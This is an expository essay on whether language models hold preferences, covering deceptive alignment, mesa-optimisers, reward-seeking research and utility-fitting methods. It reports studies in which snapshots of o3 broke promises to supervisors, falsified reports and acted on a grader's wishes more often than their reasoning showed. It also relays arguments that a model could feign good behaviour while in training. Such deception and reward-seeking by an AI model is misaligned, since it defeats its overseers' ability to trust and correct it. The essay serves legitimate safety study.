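On this account, the preferences that developers didn't choose are mostly part of the Assistant character. When developers select for helpfulness, they also get the traits that accompanied it in the pretraining text. Marks and colleagues leave open whether anything outside the Assistant also has aims. Their account seems most likely to hold when post-training is light, because a long run of reinforcement learning can strengthen strategies that no character in the pretraining text would have used.

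### An optimiser inside the network

Hubinger and colleagues warned in 2019 that a training process can produce a system whose objective differs from the one the process selects for. Evolution selected humans for having descendants, but humans want food, sex and company, and many use contraception. Hubinger and colleagues call a trained network a *mesa-optimiser* if it searches among possible plans for ones that serve an objective of its own, and they call that objective its *mesa-objective*.

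They argue that a network trained on a narrow task can store a good response to every situation it is likely to meet. With more variety, this takes too many parameters, and a compact procedure that works out a response from a goal needs fewer. Training on varied, difficult tasks should therefore favour internal search. But training scores can't distinguish between two objectives that lead to the same behaviour, as with the red doors in the maze.

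Which objective the network learns is partly an empirical question. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) put agents through more than 100 different training sequences and observed them in over 250 unfamiliar environments. They found that salient features drove how the agents generalised. This suggests that an agent in the maze would go for redness if colour stood out more than shape.

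Hubinger and colleagues worried most about *deceptive alignment*. A network with an objective that extends beyond the current round of training would have a reason to behave exactly as its developers want for now if it could tell it was in training and expected the threat of modification to end eventually. Behaving well would help preserve its objective, so its good behaviour would be no evidence of good aims.

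It is less clear how a mesa-objective would arise from pretraining alone. Predicting a chess grandmaster's next move may well require some search, but the search is for the move the grandmaster would play. This search would be part of the prediction, and would no longer be relevant once the text moved on to another subject.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares extend the argument to future AI in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Evolution gave humans a taste for sweetness because sweet food contained energy, and humans went on to invent sucralose, which tastes sweet and has almost no calories. They expect machine learning to produce a tangle of drives that happened to correlate with high scores in training. A powerful enough AI would find new ways to satisfy those drives, as humans did with sucralose, and those ways would not involve people.

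Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, replies that strange drives would be disastrous in an AI that pursued long-term outcomes as hard as it could, but that nobody needs to build such an AI. Developers need systems that follow instructions safely. For that, the most important motivations are those that lead a system to reject harmful actions, much as an honest person turns down a bribe without first calculating its effects. Those motivations could be quite alien as long as they led to safe behaviour on the dangerous inputs the system actually met. He points out that image classifiers make mistakes no human would make and are still reliable enough for many uses.

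Carlsmith admits that this leaves several problems. An AI with some long-term goals as well as prohibitions may look for the nearest plan that the prohibitions don't cover. Alien motives are also harder to predict in new situations. He is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares but shares their alarm at relying on such motives in machines smarter than humans. The comparison with image classifiers is weakest here, because an agent that plans around a prohibition looks for gaps in it, while a classifier doesn't look for inputs that will expose its mistakes. His reply is more convincing for an assistant with few long-term goals, and whether training produces assistants like that depends largely on reinforcement learning.

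### Reinforcement learning scores results

*Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) lists reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) as one of the three main methods of post-training. In RLVR, the model makes a complete attempt at a task such as fixing a bug, often writing thousands of tokens and running commands. An automatic *grader* then scores the result, perhaps by running tests, and training makes the steps in high-scoring attempts more likely.

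In this kind of training, early tokens get credit for their effect on later ones. For example, opening the right file at the start is rewarded because of what it makes possible later. Such training can reward planning as well as exploiting a flaw in the tests.

High reward doesn't have to become the model's objective, though. In a well-known experiment, an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run right whether or not the coin was there. It had learned a behavior that coincided with reward in training, without any concept of reward. A language model could instead pursue reward itself, because it may know that a grader exists and can reason about what the grader will check. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines a model as *reward-seeking* to the extent that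 it has a notion of its grader and acts on its beliefs about what will score well. Developers use graders to stand in for what they want, so a model that pursues the grader's approval for its own sake has an objective they did not choose.

### Setting the grader against the user

A model that serves its users and a model that serves its grader behave identically as long as the users and the grader want the same thing. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI created cases where the two wanted different things. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt was unreliable because models sometimes recognised the test. One model concluded that the stated preference was a trap and sided with OpenAI's leadership instead.

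They changed the models' beliefs by fine-tuning them on invented news articles, memos, academic papers and other documents that treated a false claim as fact. One set described graders that reward list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, over the longer for-loop. Each claim about one party's preference took about 4,600 documents. The documents described only what the party preferred, not how AI models responded, so that the models had no behaviour to copy.

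A single false belief turned out not to be enough. A model that learns that graders like comprehensions may infer that users like them too, and write them to please the users. The researchers therefore trained two copies of each model. In one copy's documents the grader preferred comprehensions and users preferred for-loops, and in the other's the preferences were reversed. Their measure is the difference between the two:

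grader gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them and users don't) − (rate when users prefer them and the grader doesn't).

If the first copy wrote comprehensions 70 percent of the time and the second 30 percent, the gap would be 40 points in the grader's favour. A model that sided with users would have a negative gap. The researchers repeated the comparison with two other style choices, and with OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law in place of users.

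They also tested the method on models whose preferences they already knew. They trained three versions of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership, and on short Python tasks the gaps favoured the party each version was trained to please. Another version, which Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests, had a mean gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. In a shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, the researchers add that a model based on Kimi K2.5 showed a much smaller change, which matched Redwood's view that training had instilled cheating less thoroughly in that model.

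### What happened to o3

The main results come from snapshots of OpenAI's o3 during a reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour tended to grow as the run went on. Gaps between other parties, such as between users and EU law, changed comparatively little, so the model was becoming more responsive to graders in particular rather than to authorities in general.

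A second experiment tested honesty instead of code style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, and then found that it could not finish the task without that tool. One copy had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
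|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The odds of a broken promise were about twice as high in the first condition for the early snapshot, and nearly 70 times as high for the late one. The same pattern appeared in a test where the model could falsify regulatory reports.

The late snapshot broke its promise 87 percent of the time after learning that the grader rewarded finishing, but it had done so about as often before reading any of the documents, so this information changed little. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty brought the rate down to 9 percent. The late model could behave honestly, but whether it did depended heavily on what it believed would score well.

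In other tests, some of the snapshots reasoned openly about graders. When asked for a random odd number, a late snapshot noticed a stray block of data describing a grader that rewarded even numbers, and answered 4. On evaluations designed to bring out reward-seeking, the snapshots mentioned the grader in their reasoning in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39 to 42 percent, so reading the reasoning alone would probably miss some cases.

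This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce an unchosen disposition that affects behaviour, which is the third of the four claims set out earlier. It is weaker evidence for the fourth, that a model pursues a goal across situations. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular range of inputs, and they measured it mostly in coding, where they expected it to be strongest. The public version of o3 had safety training that these snapshots lacked. The method also doesn't distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect some other objective, as in deceptive alignment.

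The effect may not be general either. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with public snapshots from before and after RLVR, and did not find the effect. This may be because Olmo's reinforcement learning was lighter than o3's, but a null result from a course project can't establish that.

### Why reward-seeking might spread

*Physics of RL*, a 2026 blog post, gives a simple mathematical model of how this could happen. *Physics of RL* divides a model's attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that don't. The share of the first kind changes much as the share of a gene does under natural selection. In the simplest version of such a process,

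d*p*/d*t* = *p*(1 − *p*)(*R* − *L*),

where *p* is the share of attempts that reason about reward, *R* is their average score and *L* is the average score of the rest. If reasoning about reward helps, *p* grows, slowly at first. With an advantage of 0.2, *p* grows about 25 times faster when half of all attempts reason about reward than when one in a hundred does.

*R* and *L* also change, because the model improves at whatever it practises. On a single task, direct methods can become dominant even if they start out slightly worse, since they are more common at first and get most of the practice. On many tasks, a habit of reasoning about reward can carry over from one to the next, unlike a trick specific to one task. In the post's simulations, training had to be more varied for reward-seeking to become dominant when it was rarer at the start. The post describes several of its assumptions as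 unrealistic, including that skill at direct methods never helps a model that reasons about reward.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, addresses the broader question of why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that quantifies the training pressures behind these changes. The researchers tested it on several models and training set-ups.

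Rough arithmetic shows why more varied training might favour reward-seeking, as *Physics of RL* proposes. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 attempts, spread evenly over a set of environments. A trick that works in only one environment can help in up to 10,000 attempts if there are 10 environments, but in at most 10 attempts if there are 10,000. Working out what the grader will check can help in all 100,000 attempts in either case.

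But working out what the user wants can help in all of them too. Variety favours general strategies over narrow ones, but it doesn't by itself favour working out what the grader rewards over working out what the user wants. Reward-seeking should gain on honest instruction-following mainly where the grader rewards something other than what the user wants, for example when a program can pass its tests without solving the problem. Fixing such flaws would remove some of the pressure towards reward-seeking, though a reward-seeker that did well on sound tests would still go unnoticed.

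Other motives could do well under the same pressure, and Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motives similar to reward-seeking are at least as plausible. Reinforcement learning can also generalize traits that developers want. OpenAI researchers mixed a small amount of training on beneficial traits into a broader post-training run. The model became more truthful and more open to correction, and it did better on tests of deception and reward hacking that were unlike anything in its training. These improvements held up under adversarial pressure. Which traits generalize seems to depend a good deal on what the graders reward.

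### Telling the accounts apart

These accounts lead to different expectations about where preferences should appear and how they should change with scale.

| Account | Base models | Post-trained models | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Preferences change with the character that the text implies | A prompt can still bring out other characters with other preferences | Each character becomes more convincing and consistent, but the network gains no goal of its own |
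| Persona selection | A mixture of characters' preferences | One fairly stable and largely human-like set, which belongs to the Assistant | The Assistant becomes more consistent |
| Internal optimiser | Possible, though next-token training gives little reason for it | One objective behind every character, perhaps hidden | More likely as tasks become harder and more varied, and harder to detect |
| Reward-seeking | Little or none | Behaviour changes with beliefs about the grader | Grows with the amount and variety of reinforcement learning |

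More than one account could be true of the same model. For example, an Assistant persona might seek reward on coding tasks and show ordinary human-like preferences in conversation. Rising consistency alone won't distinguish the accounts, because most of them allow for it. Researchers can learn more by changing the persona and seeing which preferences remain, or by comparing snapshots from before and after reinforcement learning, as Højmark and colleagues did.

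Reward-seeking would also make it harder to infer a model's values from its answers. A forced choice between two outcomes usually does not specify a grader, so a reward-seeking model may infer one from the wording and give the answer it expects to score well. Its answers could be highly consistent, but a utility function fitted to them would then describe the model's beliefs about graders.

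## How is a utility function recovered from a model's answers?

Mazeika and colleagues ask a model many forced-choice questions, each answered "A" or "B", and fit a statistical model of noisy choice to the answers. The fit produces a set of numbers, the utility function. The method works on any model that can print a letter, and other researchers now use versions of it. But the numbers depend on several assumptions, some of which greatly affect what the utilities mean.

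### Asking the questions

The procedure starts with 500 outcomes, each written as a short sentence. Some happen to the model, such as receiving a horse or becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, and others to the world, such as an asteroid strike or a rise in interest rates. Each prompt presents two outcomes as "Option A" and "Option B", asks which implied state of the world the model would prefer, and tells it to reply with only the letter.

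The model answers each question 20 times, 10 with the outcomes in one order and 10 with them swapped. Answers to the same prompt can vary because Mazeika and colleagues set the *temperature*, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token, to 1. At that setting, the model picks each token with the probability it has assigned to it. At 0, it would always pick the most probable token, so repeating a prompt would produce the same answer. If 16 of the 20 answers favour the horse over the job at McDonald's, the researchers record an 80 percent preference for the horse.

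Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, and comparing them all would take about 2.5 million answers. Mazeika and colleagues ask about only 8,965 pairs, roughly 7 percent. They start with random pairs, arranged so that each outcome appears in two, and fit provisional scores to the answers. Then they repeatedly add pairs whose scores are close and whose outcomes have had few comparisons, and fit the scores again. Close pairs are more informative because the model's choice is easier to predict when the scores are far apart.

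The comparisons also have to link all the outcomes, directly or through other outcomes. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models choose between tasks and then start on the one they chose. One experiment used ten categories of 20 questions each, but the models compared each question only with the questions in the same position in the other categories. This leaves 20 groups with no comparisons between them, so the groups' relative positions depend on an assumption built into the fit. For this reason Wang and colleagues measured consistency only within groups.

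### Fitting the scores

Mazeika and colleagues fit a *Thurstonian* model, which is one kind of *random utility model*. In a random utility model each option has a score plus some noise, and the chooser picks whichever option has the higher total on that occasion. In the Thurstonian version the noise follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Each outcome *o* has a mean utility μ(*o*) and a variance σ²(*o*), which says how much its utility varies between draws. If the draws for *x* and *y* are independent, then

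P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) ),

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. Suppose the horse has a mean of 1.0, the job has a mean of 0.2, and both have a variance of 0.5. The model should then choose the horse with probability

Φ( (1.0 − 0.2) / √(0.5 + 0.5) ) = Φ(0.8) ≈ 0.79,

or about 16 times in 20. With variances of 2 instead of 0.5, the same means would give only Φ(0.4) ≈ 0.66.

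Fitting reverses this calculation. A computer adjusts a mean and a variance for each outcome, 1,000 numbers in all, until the predicted probabilities match the observed ones as closely as possible, and the resulting means are the fitted utilities.

The distances between these utilities come from how evenly the model's answers split, whereas the holiday example used gambles. A 50–50 split gives two outcomes equal utility and a 16–4 split puts them some distance apart, on the assumption that a model's answers vary more when it values the outcomes similarly. A model that answered 20–0 on every pair would give a ranking but no information about distances. Mazeika and colleagues varied the temperature for two models and found that the mean utilities hardly changed, with correlations above 0.99.

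The common alternative is the *Bradley–Terry* model, which gives each option a single score θ:

P(*x* over *y*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ(*x*) − θ(*y*))).

This is also a random utility model. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) shows that choice probabilities of this form follow when the noise has a slightly lopsided distribution, called a Gumbel distribution, instead of a normal one. The two models measure utility in different units, so a gap of 0.8 gives a probability of 0.69 here, and a gap of 1.31 gives the same 0.79 as before. Chawla and colleagues add a chance that the language model picks at random regardless of the scores, because language models often refuse to choose in moral dilemmas and may state that their pick is random.

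Neither formula can represent a cycle, so the fit treats any cycles in a model's choices as noise.

### Checking the fit

A computer can fit utilities to any set of answers, even random ones. With 1,000 adjustable numbers, the fit will also match some of the chance variation in the answers used for fitting. Mazeika and colleagues therefore test the utilities on other pairs, drawn at random. *Held-out accuracy* is the share of these pairs in which the model more often chose the outcome with the higher fitted utility.

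Two other measures come directly from the answers. *Average confidence* is the share of answers favoring the more popular outcome in each pair, averaged over pairs. The *cycle rate* is the share of triples of outcomes whose comparisons form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

A model that chose by tossing a coin would have a held-out accuracy of about 50 percent. Its cycle rate would be about 25 percent, because three comparisons can come out in eight ways and two of the eight are cycles. Its average confidence would be 58.8 percent, the average size of the larger share in 20 tosses, which seldom split exactly 10–10. Mazeika and colleagues found a very close figure when they simulated such a model.

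| | Simulated coin-tosser | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 58.7% | 90.3% |
| Held-out accuracy | 50.3% | 92.0% |
| Logarithm of cycle probability | −0.484 | −1.61 |

If the logarithms are base 10, the cycle probabilities are about 33 percent and 2.5 percent. The first is above the expected 25 percent, so the measure is probably not a simple count of cycles. Either way, GPT-4o is clearly not answering at random.

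The 92 percent accuracy was measured on random pairs, which include many easy ones, such as the horse and the asteroid, so the utilities may do a good deal worse on close decisions. Accuracy also ignores the strength of a preference, since an 11–9 split counts the same as 20–0. Chawla and colleagues use a stricter score, the squared difference between the predicted and observed probabilities. If the utilities predict 55 percent for an option that the model picks 95 percent of the time, the prediction counts as correct under held-out accuracy but has a squared error of 0.4² = 0.16.

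Confidence means little without the other two measures, because even the imaginary model with cyclic preferences among the three clinics would have an average confidence of 100 percent.

### When the model always prints "A"

Many models favour an option because of where it appears in the prompt. Wang and colleagues measured this by adding a term α to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(first option *x* over second option *y*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ(*x*) − θ(*y*) + α)).

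When two tasks are equally attractive, the odds of choosing the first are e^α to 1. These odds were 257 to 1 when Llama 3.3 70B chose between professional work assignments, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured the second assignment by about 40 to 1. The direction of the bias can also change with the material. Llama 3.1 8B slightly favoured the second of two questions but strongly favoured the first of two assignments. Models that reason before answering had smaller position biases on average.

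A model choosing between "Option A" and "Option B" may be biased towards the first position or towards the letter "A". *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark for cultural values, cites one study in which the letter mattered more than the position and another that found a bias towards "A" in 43 models even after the options were shuffled. Swapping which outcome is "Option A" and which is "Option B" balances out both biases, and *GYROval* describes this as the only workable remedy when researchers can see only the text a hosted model returns. Chawla and colleagues also swap the order, and they label the options with randomly drawn letters.

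When each pair is shown in both orders, a model that always prints "A" chooses each outcome exactly 10 times. Its average confidence is 50 percent, lower than the coin-tosser's, and every pair is a tie. Mazeika and colleagues interpret such ties as indifference. In their example, GPT-4o prints "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car. In both orders, it chooses the money when the sum is $10,000 and the car when the sum is $1,000. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, likewise found that position bias appeared mainly when two options were close in utility. Mazeika and colleagues also report that averaging over the two orders markedly improves held-out accuracy for a wide range of models.

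All of this would also happen if position pushed every choice by a fixed amount. A fixed push changes the answer only when the preference is weaker than the push, and averaging over the two orders cancels it whatever its cause. Averaging can also erase a real preference. If two outcomes' Bradley–Terry scores differ by 0.5, an unbiased model would choose the better one 62 percent of the time. With a push (α) of 5, somewhat less than for Llama 3.3 70B, the model picks the better outcome 99.6 percent of the time when it comes first and 1.1 percent when it comes second. The average is 50.3 percent, and 20 answers, ten in each order, will usually split 10–10. Estimating α can't recover the preference if every answer is "A", though a researcher who could see the model's token probabilities might still detect it.

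*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 70B, when comparing its own product descriptions with rival texts, decided 72 percent of the cases by position. It favoured the model-written text in 83 percent of the cases it decided by content, but in only 63 percent of all trials. Position bias can also vary between runs. In two runs of the same test on the same day, GPT-3.5 chose the first text 11 percent of the time and then 49 percent.

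Testing sums of money that are closer together could show whether the model is indifferent or whether its answers hide a preference. A model that is indifferent between a car and $3,000 should choose $3,100 over the car. If it answered "A" in both orders for every sum from $2,000 to $8,000, then either the effect of position would be overriding its preferences or it would have a preferential gap of the kind Thornley describes. The three sums in the GPT-4o example are too far apart to distinguish indifference from these alternatives. Until someone runs the finer test, a 10–10 split is best taken to mean that the model has no preference strong enough to overcome the effect of position.

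How researchers count these cases also affects the cycle rate. If they ask about each pair once, in random order, the choices of a model that always answers "A" look random and form cycles in about a quarter of triples. Wang and colleagues count cycles in the observed choices, so position bias raises the rates they report. They argue that such choices are incoherent whatever the cause, whereas Mazeika and colleagues think order effects leave the underlying preferences intact.

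### Questions of fact produce utilities too

Chawla and colleagues used the same kind of forced choice to ask seven models "Which city has the greater population?" about 50 American cities. Their method found a single scale, or very nearly one, for three of the models. The scale summarises the models' beliefs about population and is not evidence that they want cities to be large, even though the mathematics is the same as for preferences.

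A scale can fit a model's answers without reflecting knowledge. A single scale was again enough for three models when they were asked which of two radioactive isotopes has the longer half-life. Chawla and colleagues suggest that models with partial knowledge get confused in several ways, while those without it may fall back on one uninformative ranking. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) found that models often fail to apply the numerical knowledge they have when they compare two things, and that superficial features influence their answers. A scale fitted to answers about city populations might therefore partly measure something else, such as how often a city's name appears in the training text.

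Consistency across wordings also doesn't establish what a scale measures. *World Models and Consistent Mistakes in LLMs* (Wolfram and Schein, 2025) reports that GPT-4o makes the same factual mistakes regardless of a question's wording or language. But its answers often disagreed across substantially different prompts that relied on the same information.

A model given Mazeika and colleagues' prompt, which asks which outcome it would prefer, could answer by judging which one most people would call better news. Its answers would be consistent because public opinion about such outcomes is fairly consistent, but they might not express the model's own preferences. Researchers could check this by asking about the same 500 outcomes twice, once with the original prompt and once asking which outcome most people would prefer. If the two sets of utilities were almost identical, the first set would be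 poor evidence that the model had preferences of its own. Any outcomes whose utilities differed would be the ones to investigate.

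## Do larger models choose more consistently?

Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to the choices of 23 models, 18 with downloadable weights and 5 proprietary, and found that the fit was better for more capable models. They measured capability by score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general and professional knowledge. The correlation between MMLU score and held-out accuracy was 0.756, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. GPT-4o, among the most capable of the 23, had a held-out accuracy of 92.0 percent, compared with 50.3 percent for choices made by coin toss.

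Mazeika and colleagues describe this as a trend with scale, but MMLU doesn't measure size. Their list includes three 70-billion-parameter Llama models from different generations, which were trained differently. The squared correlation between MMLU score and accuracy is 0.57, so MMLU score accounts for a little over half of the variation in accuracy. Average confidence correlated more strongly with MMLU score, at 0.87.

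Some of this improvement probably comes from weaker position bias. Mazeika and colleagues report that larger models less often choose the same letter when the two options are swapped, though even the best models sometimes do. This produces ties, which no utility function can predict better than chance. Suppose a small model answers 40 percent of pairs by position, and the utilities predict half of these ties and all of its other answers. Their accuracy is 80 percent. For a larger model that answers only 10 percent of pairs by position, accuracy would be 95 percent, even if the preferences behind its other answers were no more consistent than the small model's.

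Mazeika and colleagues interpret the rise in confidence as growing completeness. But preferences are complete if, for every pair of options, the model either prefers one or is indifferent between them. If ties show indifference, as Mazeika and colleagues assume, the small model's preferences were already complete. Wang and colleagues also found fewer cycles in more capable models, in choices that the models had to carry out, but the trend weakened when they excluded models with strong position bias.

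### How often do the best models go in circles?

Mazeika and colleagues have written since the first version of their paper, in February 2025, that the probability of a cycle drops below 1 percent in the largest models. But their chart plots the base-10 logarithm of that probability, and GPT-4o's value of −1.61 means about 2.5 percent. A probability below 1 percent would have a logarithm below −2, which is the lowest number on the chart's axis. Another large model may have come down to about 1 percent.

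Even 2.5 percent is about a thirteenth of the rate that choosing by coin toss would produce on the same measure. But random triples, like random pairs, include few close decisions, where contradictions should be most common.

### Improving an outcome one step at a time

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested models on small differences between options. They reasoned that anyone who prefers A to B should, except in unusual cases, also prefer an improved version of A to B. For example, someone's preferences form a cycle if they prefer a generator to a kayak, a better generator to the original one, and the kayak to the better generator.

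A utility function fitted to a fixed list of outcomes can't reveal this kind of cycle, because it assigns no utility to the better generator. Held-out accuracy can't reveal it either, because the held-out pairs are new combinations of outcomes already on the list.

Ajayi and colleagues started with 510 outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' set and dropped those with no quality that could vary by degrees, such as a law that either passes or doesn't. For each remaining outcome, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three worse versions and three better ones, making a seven-step *ladder* with the original in the middle. The steps vary quality but not quantity, so a generator might go from poor to excellent while the number of generators stays the same.

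Human reviewers found problems in 35 of the 146 ladders, which Ajayi and colleagues then rewrote. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 judged all 146 in three further tests, one of which was to put each ladder's seven shuffled versions back in order. The researchers kept 100 ladders. The audit's weakest check was whether each step changed only the intended quality. Only 9 ladders passed outright, 22 failed, and 115 were inconclusive. The researchers kept the inconclusive ones unless they failed another test, so some ladders may contain unintended changes that a model could reasonably care about.

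In the main experiment, models compared each version with the same 30 statements from elsewhere in the set, 20 times each, with the order swapped half of the time. For one ladder and one comparison statement, this gives seven win rates, which should never fall as the outcome improves:

*p*₁ ≤ *p*₂ ≤ … ≤ *p*₇.

Each model produces 3,000 of these curves. Ajayi and colleagues define a model's *strict monotonicity* as the share of its curves that never fall. They tested 16 configurations, counting a model twice if they ran it both with and without reasoning. The average strict monotonicity was 59.5 percent, and the highest was 80.1 percent, for Opus 4.6 with reasoning.

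When the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they chose the better one 97.3 percent of the time. They evidently recognised the improvements, but often failed to take them into account when comparing those versions with a different outcome.

### Is the test too strict?

One dip anywhere fails the whole curve, and a dip can be as small as one answer in 20. A curve has six steps. If each step independently had a 92 percent chance of not falling, then

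0.92⁶ ≈ 0.61

of the curves would pass, which is close to the average that Ajayi and colleagues found. Real steps are not independent, but the calculation shows that a score of about 60 percent is compatible with choices that go the right way at most steps.

Ajayi and colleagues anticipated this objection and added less strict measures, which show that the models did respond to improvements, though unevenly. One measure compares each curve with the closest curve that never changes direction, which on average accounted for 93 percent of the variation in win rates. Another, the Jonckheere–Terpstra test, found a statistically reliable rising trend in 77.2 percent of curves. Knowing a version's place on its ladder also improved predictions of held-out choices in 95.1 percent of cases.

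Ajayi and colleagues think a coherent model would score near 100 percent on the strict test. That is too demanding if choices are noisy, as Mazeika and colleagues' random utility model assumes, because two neighbouring versions may be close enough in value for noise to reverse their order. However, Ajayi and colleagues set the temperature to 0, so most of the dips probably come from changes in wording rather than random sampling. If a model's choice between a generator and a kayak depends on how the prompt describes the generator, its preference is less stable than a good overall fit would suggest.

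The test is also too lenient in one respect. Despite its name, strict monotonicity allows flat stretches, so a model that always rejected an outcome, however good it became, would pass every time. Such a choice can be reasonable, as when the alternative to a better coffee mug is ending a war, but a flat curve gives little evidence about whether the model's preferences follow improvements. The average curves for Opus 4.6 are notably flat. With reasoning, it had the highest strict monotonicity of any configuration and the smallest share of rising trends, at 58.0 percent. Across all 16 configurations, the correlation between strict monotonicity and the share of rising trends is about −0.5.

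Only 10.1 percent of the curves from the base version of GLM-4.5, a Chinese open-weight model, passed the strict test. This was the lowest score of any model, yet GLM-4.5 ranked second on both of the less strict measures. In an appendix, Ajayi and colleagues suggest that its preferences followed a strong trend in the wrong direction. That can't be true of most of its curves, because 87.4 percent of them passed the Jonckheere–Terpstra test, which detects only rising trends.

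The scoring is a more likely explanation. For this model alone, Ajayi and colleagues used the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers, while the other models printed a letter. If they used those probabilities directly as win rates, the curves would almost never be exactly level, and a drop of a thousandth would count as a failure. The other models' win rates normally change in increments of 5 percentage points and can stay level for several steps along the curve.

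### Why the two studies disagree about scale

Without reasoning, strict monotonicity was 25.3 percent for Nano, the smallest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.4 models, 54.1 percent for the mid-sized Mini, and 41.3 percent for the full-size model. Mini also scored highest with reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B, an older and far less capable model, scored 60.0 percent. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that consistency doesn't emerge with scale. They conjecture that *distillation*, training a small model to imitate a larger one, may make the small model more consistent than the larger one.

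These results don't refute the earlier trend. Mazeika and colleagues compared models with MMLU scores from roughly 50 to 90 percent, the smallest with half a billion parameters. Ajayi and colleagues tested mostly much newer models, the smallest with 3 billion parameters. Consistency could rise steeply while models are still learning to read both options properly, then level off. Three models from one family are also too few to establish a trend or rule one out, especially since they may have been post-trained differently.

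The difficulty of the questions matters too. A more capable model might get much better at ranking very different outcomes, which make up most random pairs, without getting better at recognizing small improvements. Running the ladders on the 23 older models would show how much of the disagreement comes from the test rather than the choice of models. So far, the evidence supports a rise in consistency from weak chat models to good ones, but not a continuing rise among the best.

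Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, also varied how good or bad an outcome was, and found even less consistency. Eight models played a game in which they picked 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points. In five versions, picking 3 also brought a penalty, such as shutdown or deletion, whose severity ranged from 0 to 10. A sixth version offered free time for picking 2. The severity or size of the stake had a statistically significant relationship with the model's choices in 23 of the 48 combinations of model and stake. Only 5 combinations met the researchers' standard for a coherent trade-off, and 26 showed no trade-off.

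This is weak evidence of incoherence, because the prompt told the models that their goal was to maximise points. A model that picked 3 every time may have been following instructions, and preferring points to everything else on offer is consistent.

### Does reasoning help?

Ajayi and colleagues found larger gains from reasoning than from size. GPT-5.4 Nano with reasoning scored 58.2 percent, well above the full-size model without reasoning. But the gains from reasoning were large only in the GPT-5.4 family.

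| Model | Strict monotonicity, reasoning off → on | Curves with a rising trend, reasoning off → on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% → 58.2% | 86.1% → 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% → 74.3% | 82.3% → 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% → 58.6% | 77.2% → 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% → 80.1% | 63.5% → 58.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% → 74.0% | 89.6% → 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 hybrid | 79.5% → 70.7% | 79.1% → 75.8% |

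The share of curves with a rising trend fell in all six models. Reasoning may have sometimes led a model to choose the same option at every step of the ladder. This would flatten the curves and raise strict monotonicity without making the model any better at following improvements.

Ajayi and colleagues also limited the GPT-5.4 models to 150 or 200 tokens of output when reasoning was on, compared with 3,000 for the other models, and excluded any response without a readable answer. If the limit covered the models' hidden reasoning, it would have removed questions that took longer to think about, and those may be the ones where models are least consistent.

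Reasoning models also chose more consistently between gambles. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, tested 20 models and found that they fell into two groups. Changing the order of the gambles, or describing them as losses instead of gains, made little difference to reasoning models but a large difference to conversational ones. The researchers also compared related versions of open models, such as Qwen2.5 7B and its mathematical variant, and concluded that training in mathematical reasoning was a key difference between the groups. Larger models generally came closer to choosing the gamble with the highest average payoff.

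But Ge and colleagues used only three basic pairs of gambles, and a model can work out the average payoff of a gamble by arithmetic. It can't use the same arithmetic to decide whether it prefers a kayak to a carbon tax. Mathematical training could therefore make a model very consistent about gambles for money but improve the consistency of its other preferences much less.

Asking a model to explain itself before choosing can make it less consistent. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster tried this with four small models, and position bias became stronger in all of them. For Llama 3.1 8B it rose from 0.17 to 2.63, on a scale where 0 means no bias, and for Qwen 3 8B it also changed direction. The models' choices generally became more deterministic too, so anyone who measured only determinism would have thought the explanations had helped.

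### What does post-training add?

Mazeika and colleagues' trend comes from post-trained models, so it can't show whether consistency begins in pretraining. GLM-4.5 is the only model here with results for both a base and a post-trained version. Strict monotonicity was 10.1 percent for the base version and 79.5 percent for the post-trained version without reasoning. The difference in scoring could account for much of this gap, and the base version showed a rising trend more often, in 87.4 percent of curves compared with 79.1 percent for the post-trained version. Scoring both versions from their token probabilities would make the comparison fair.

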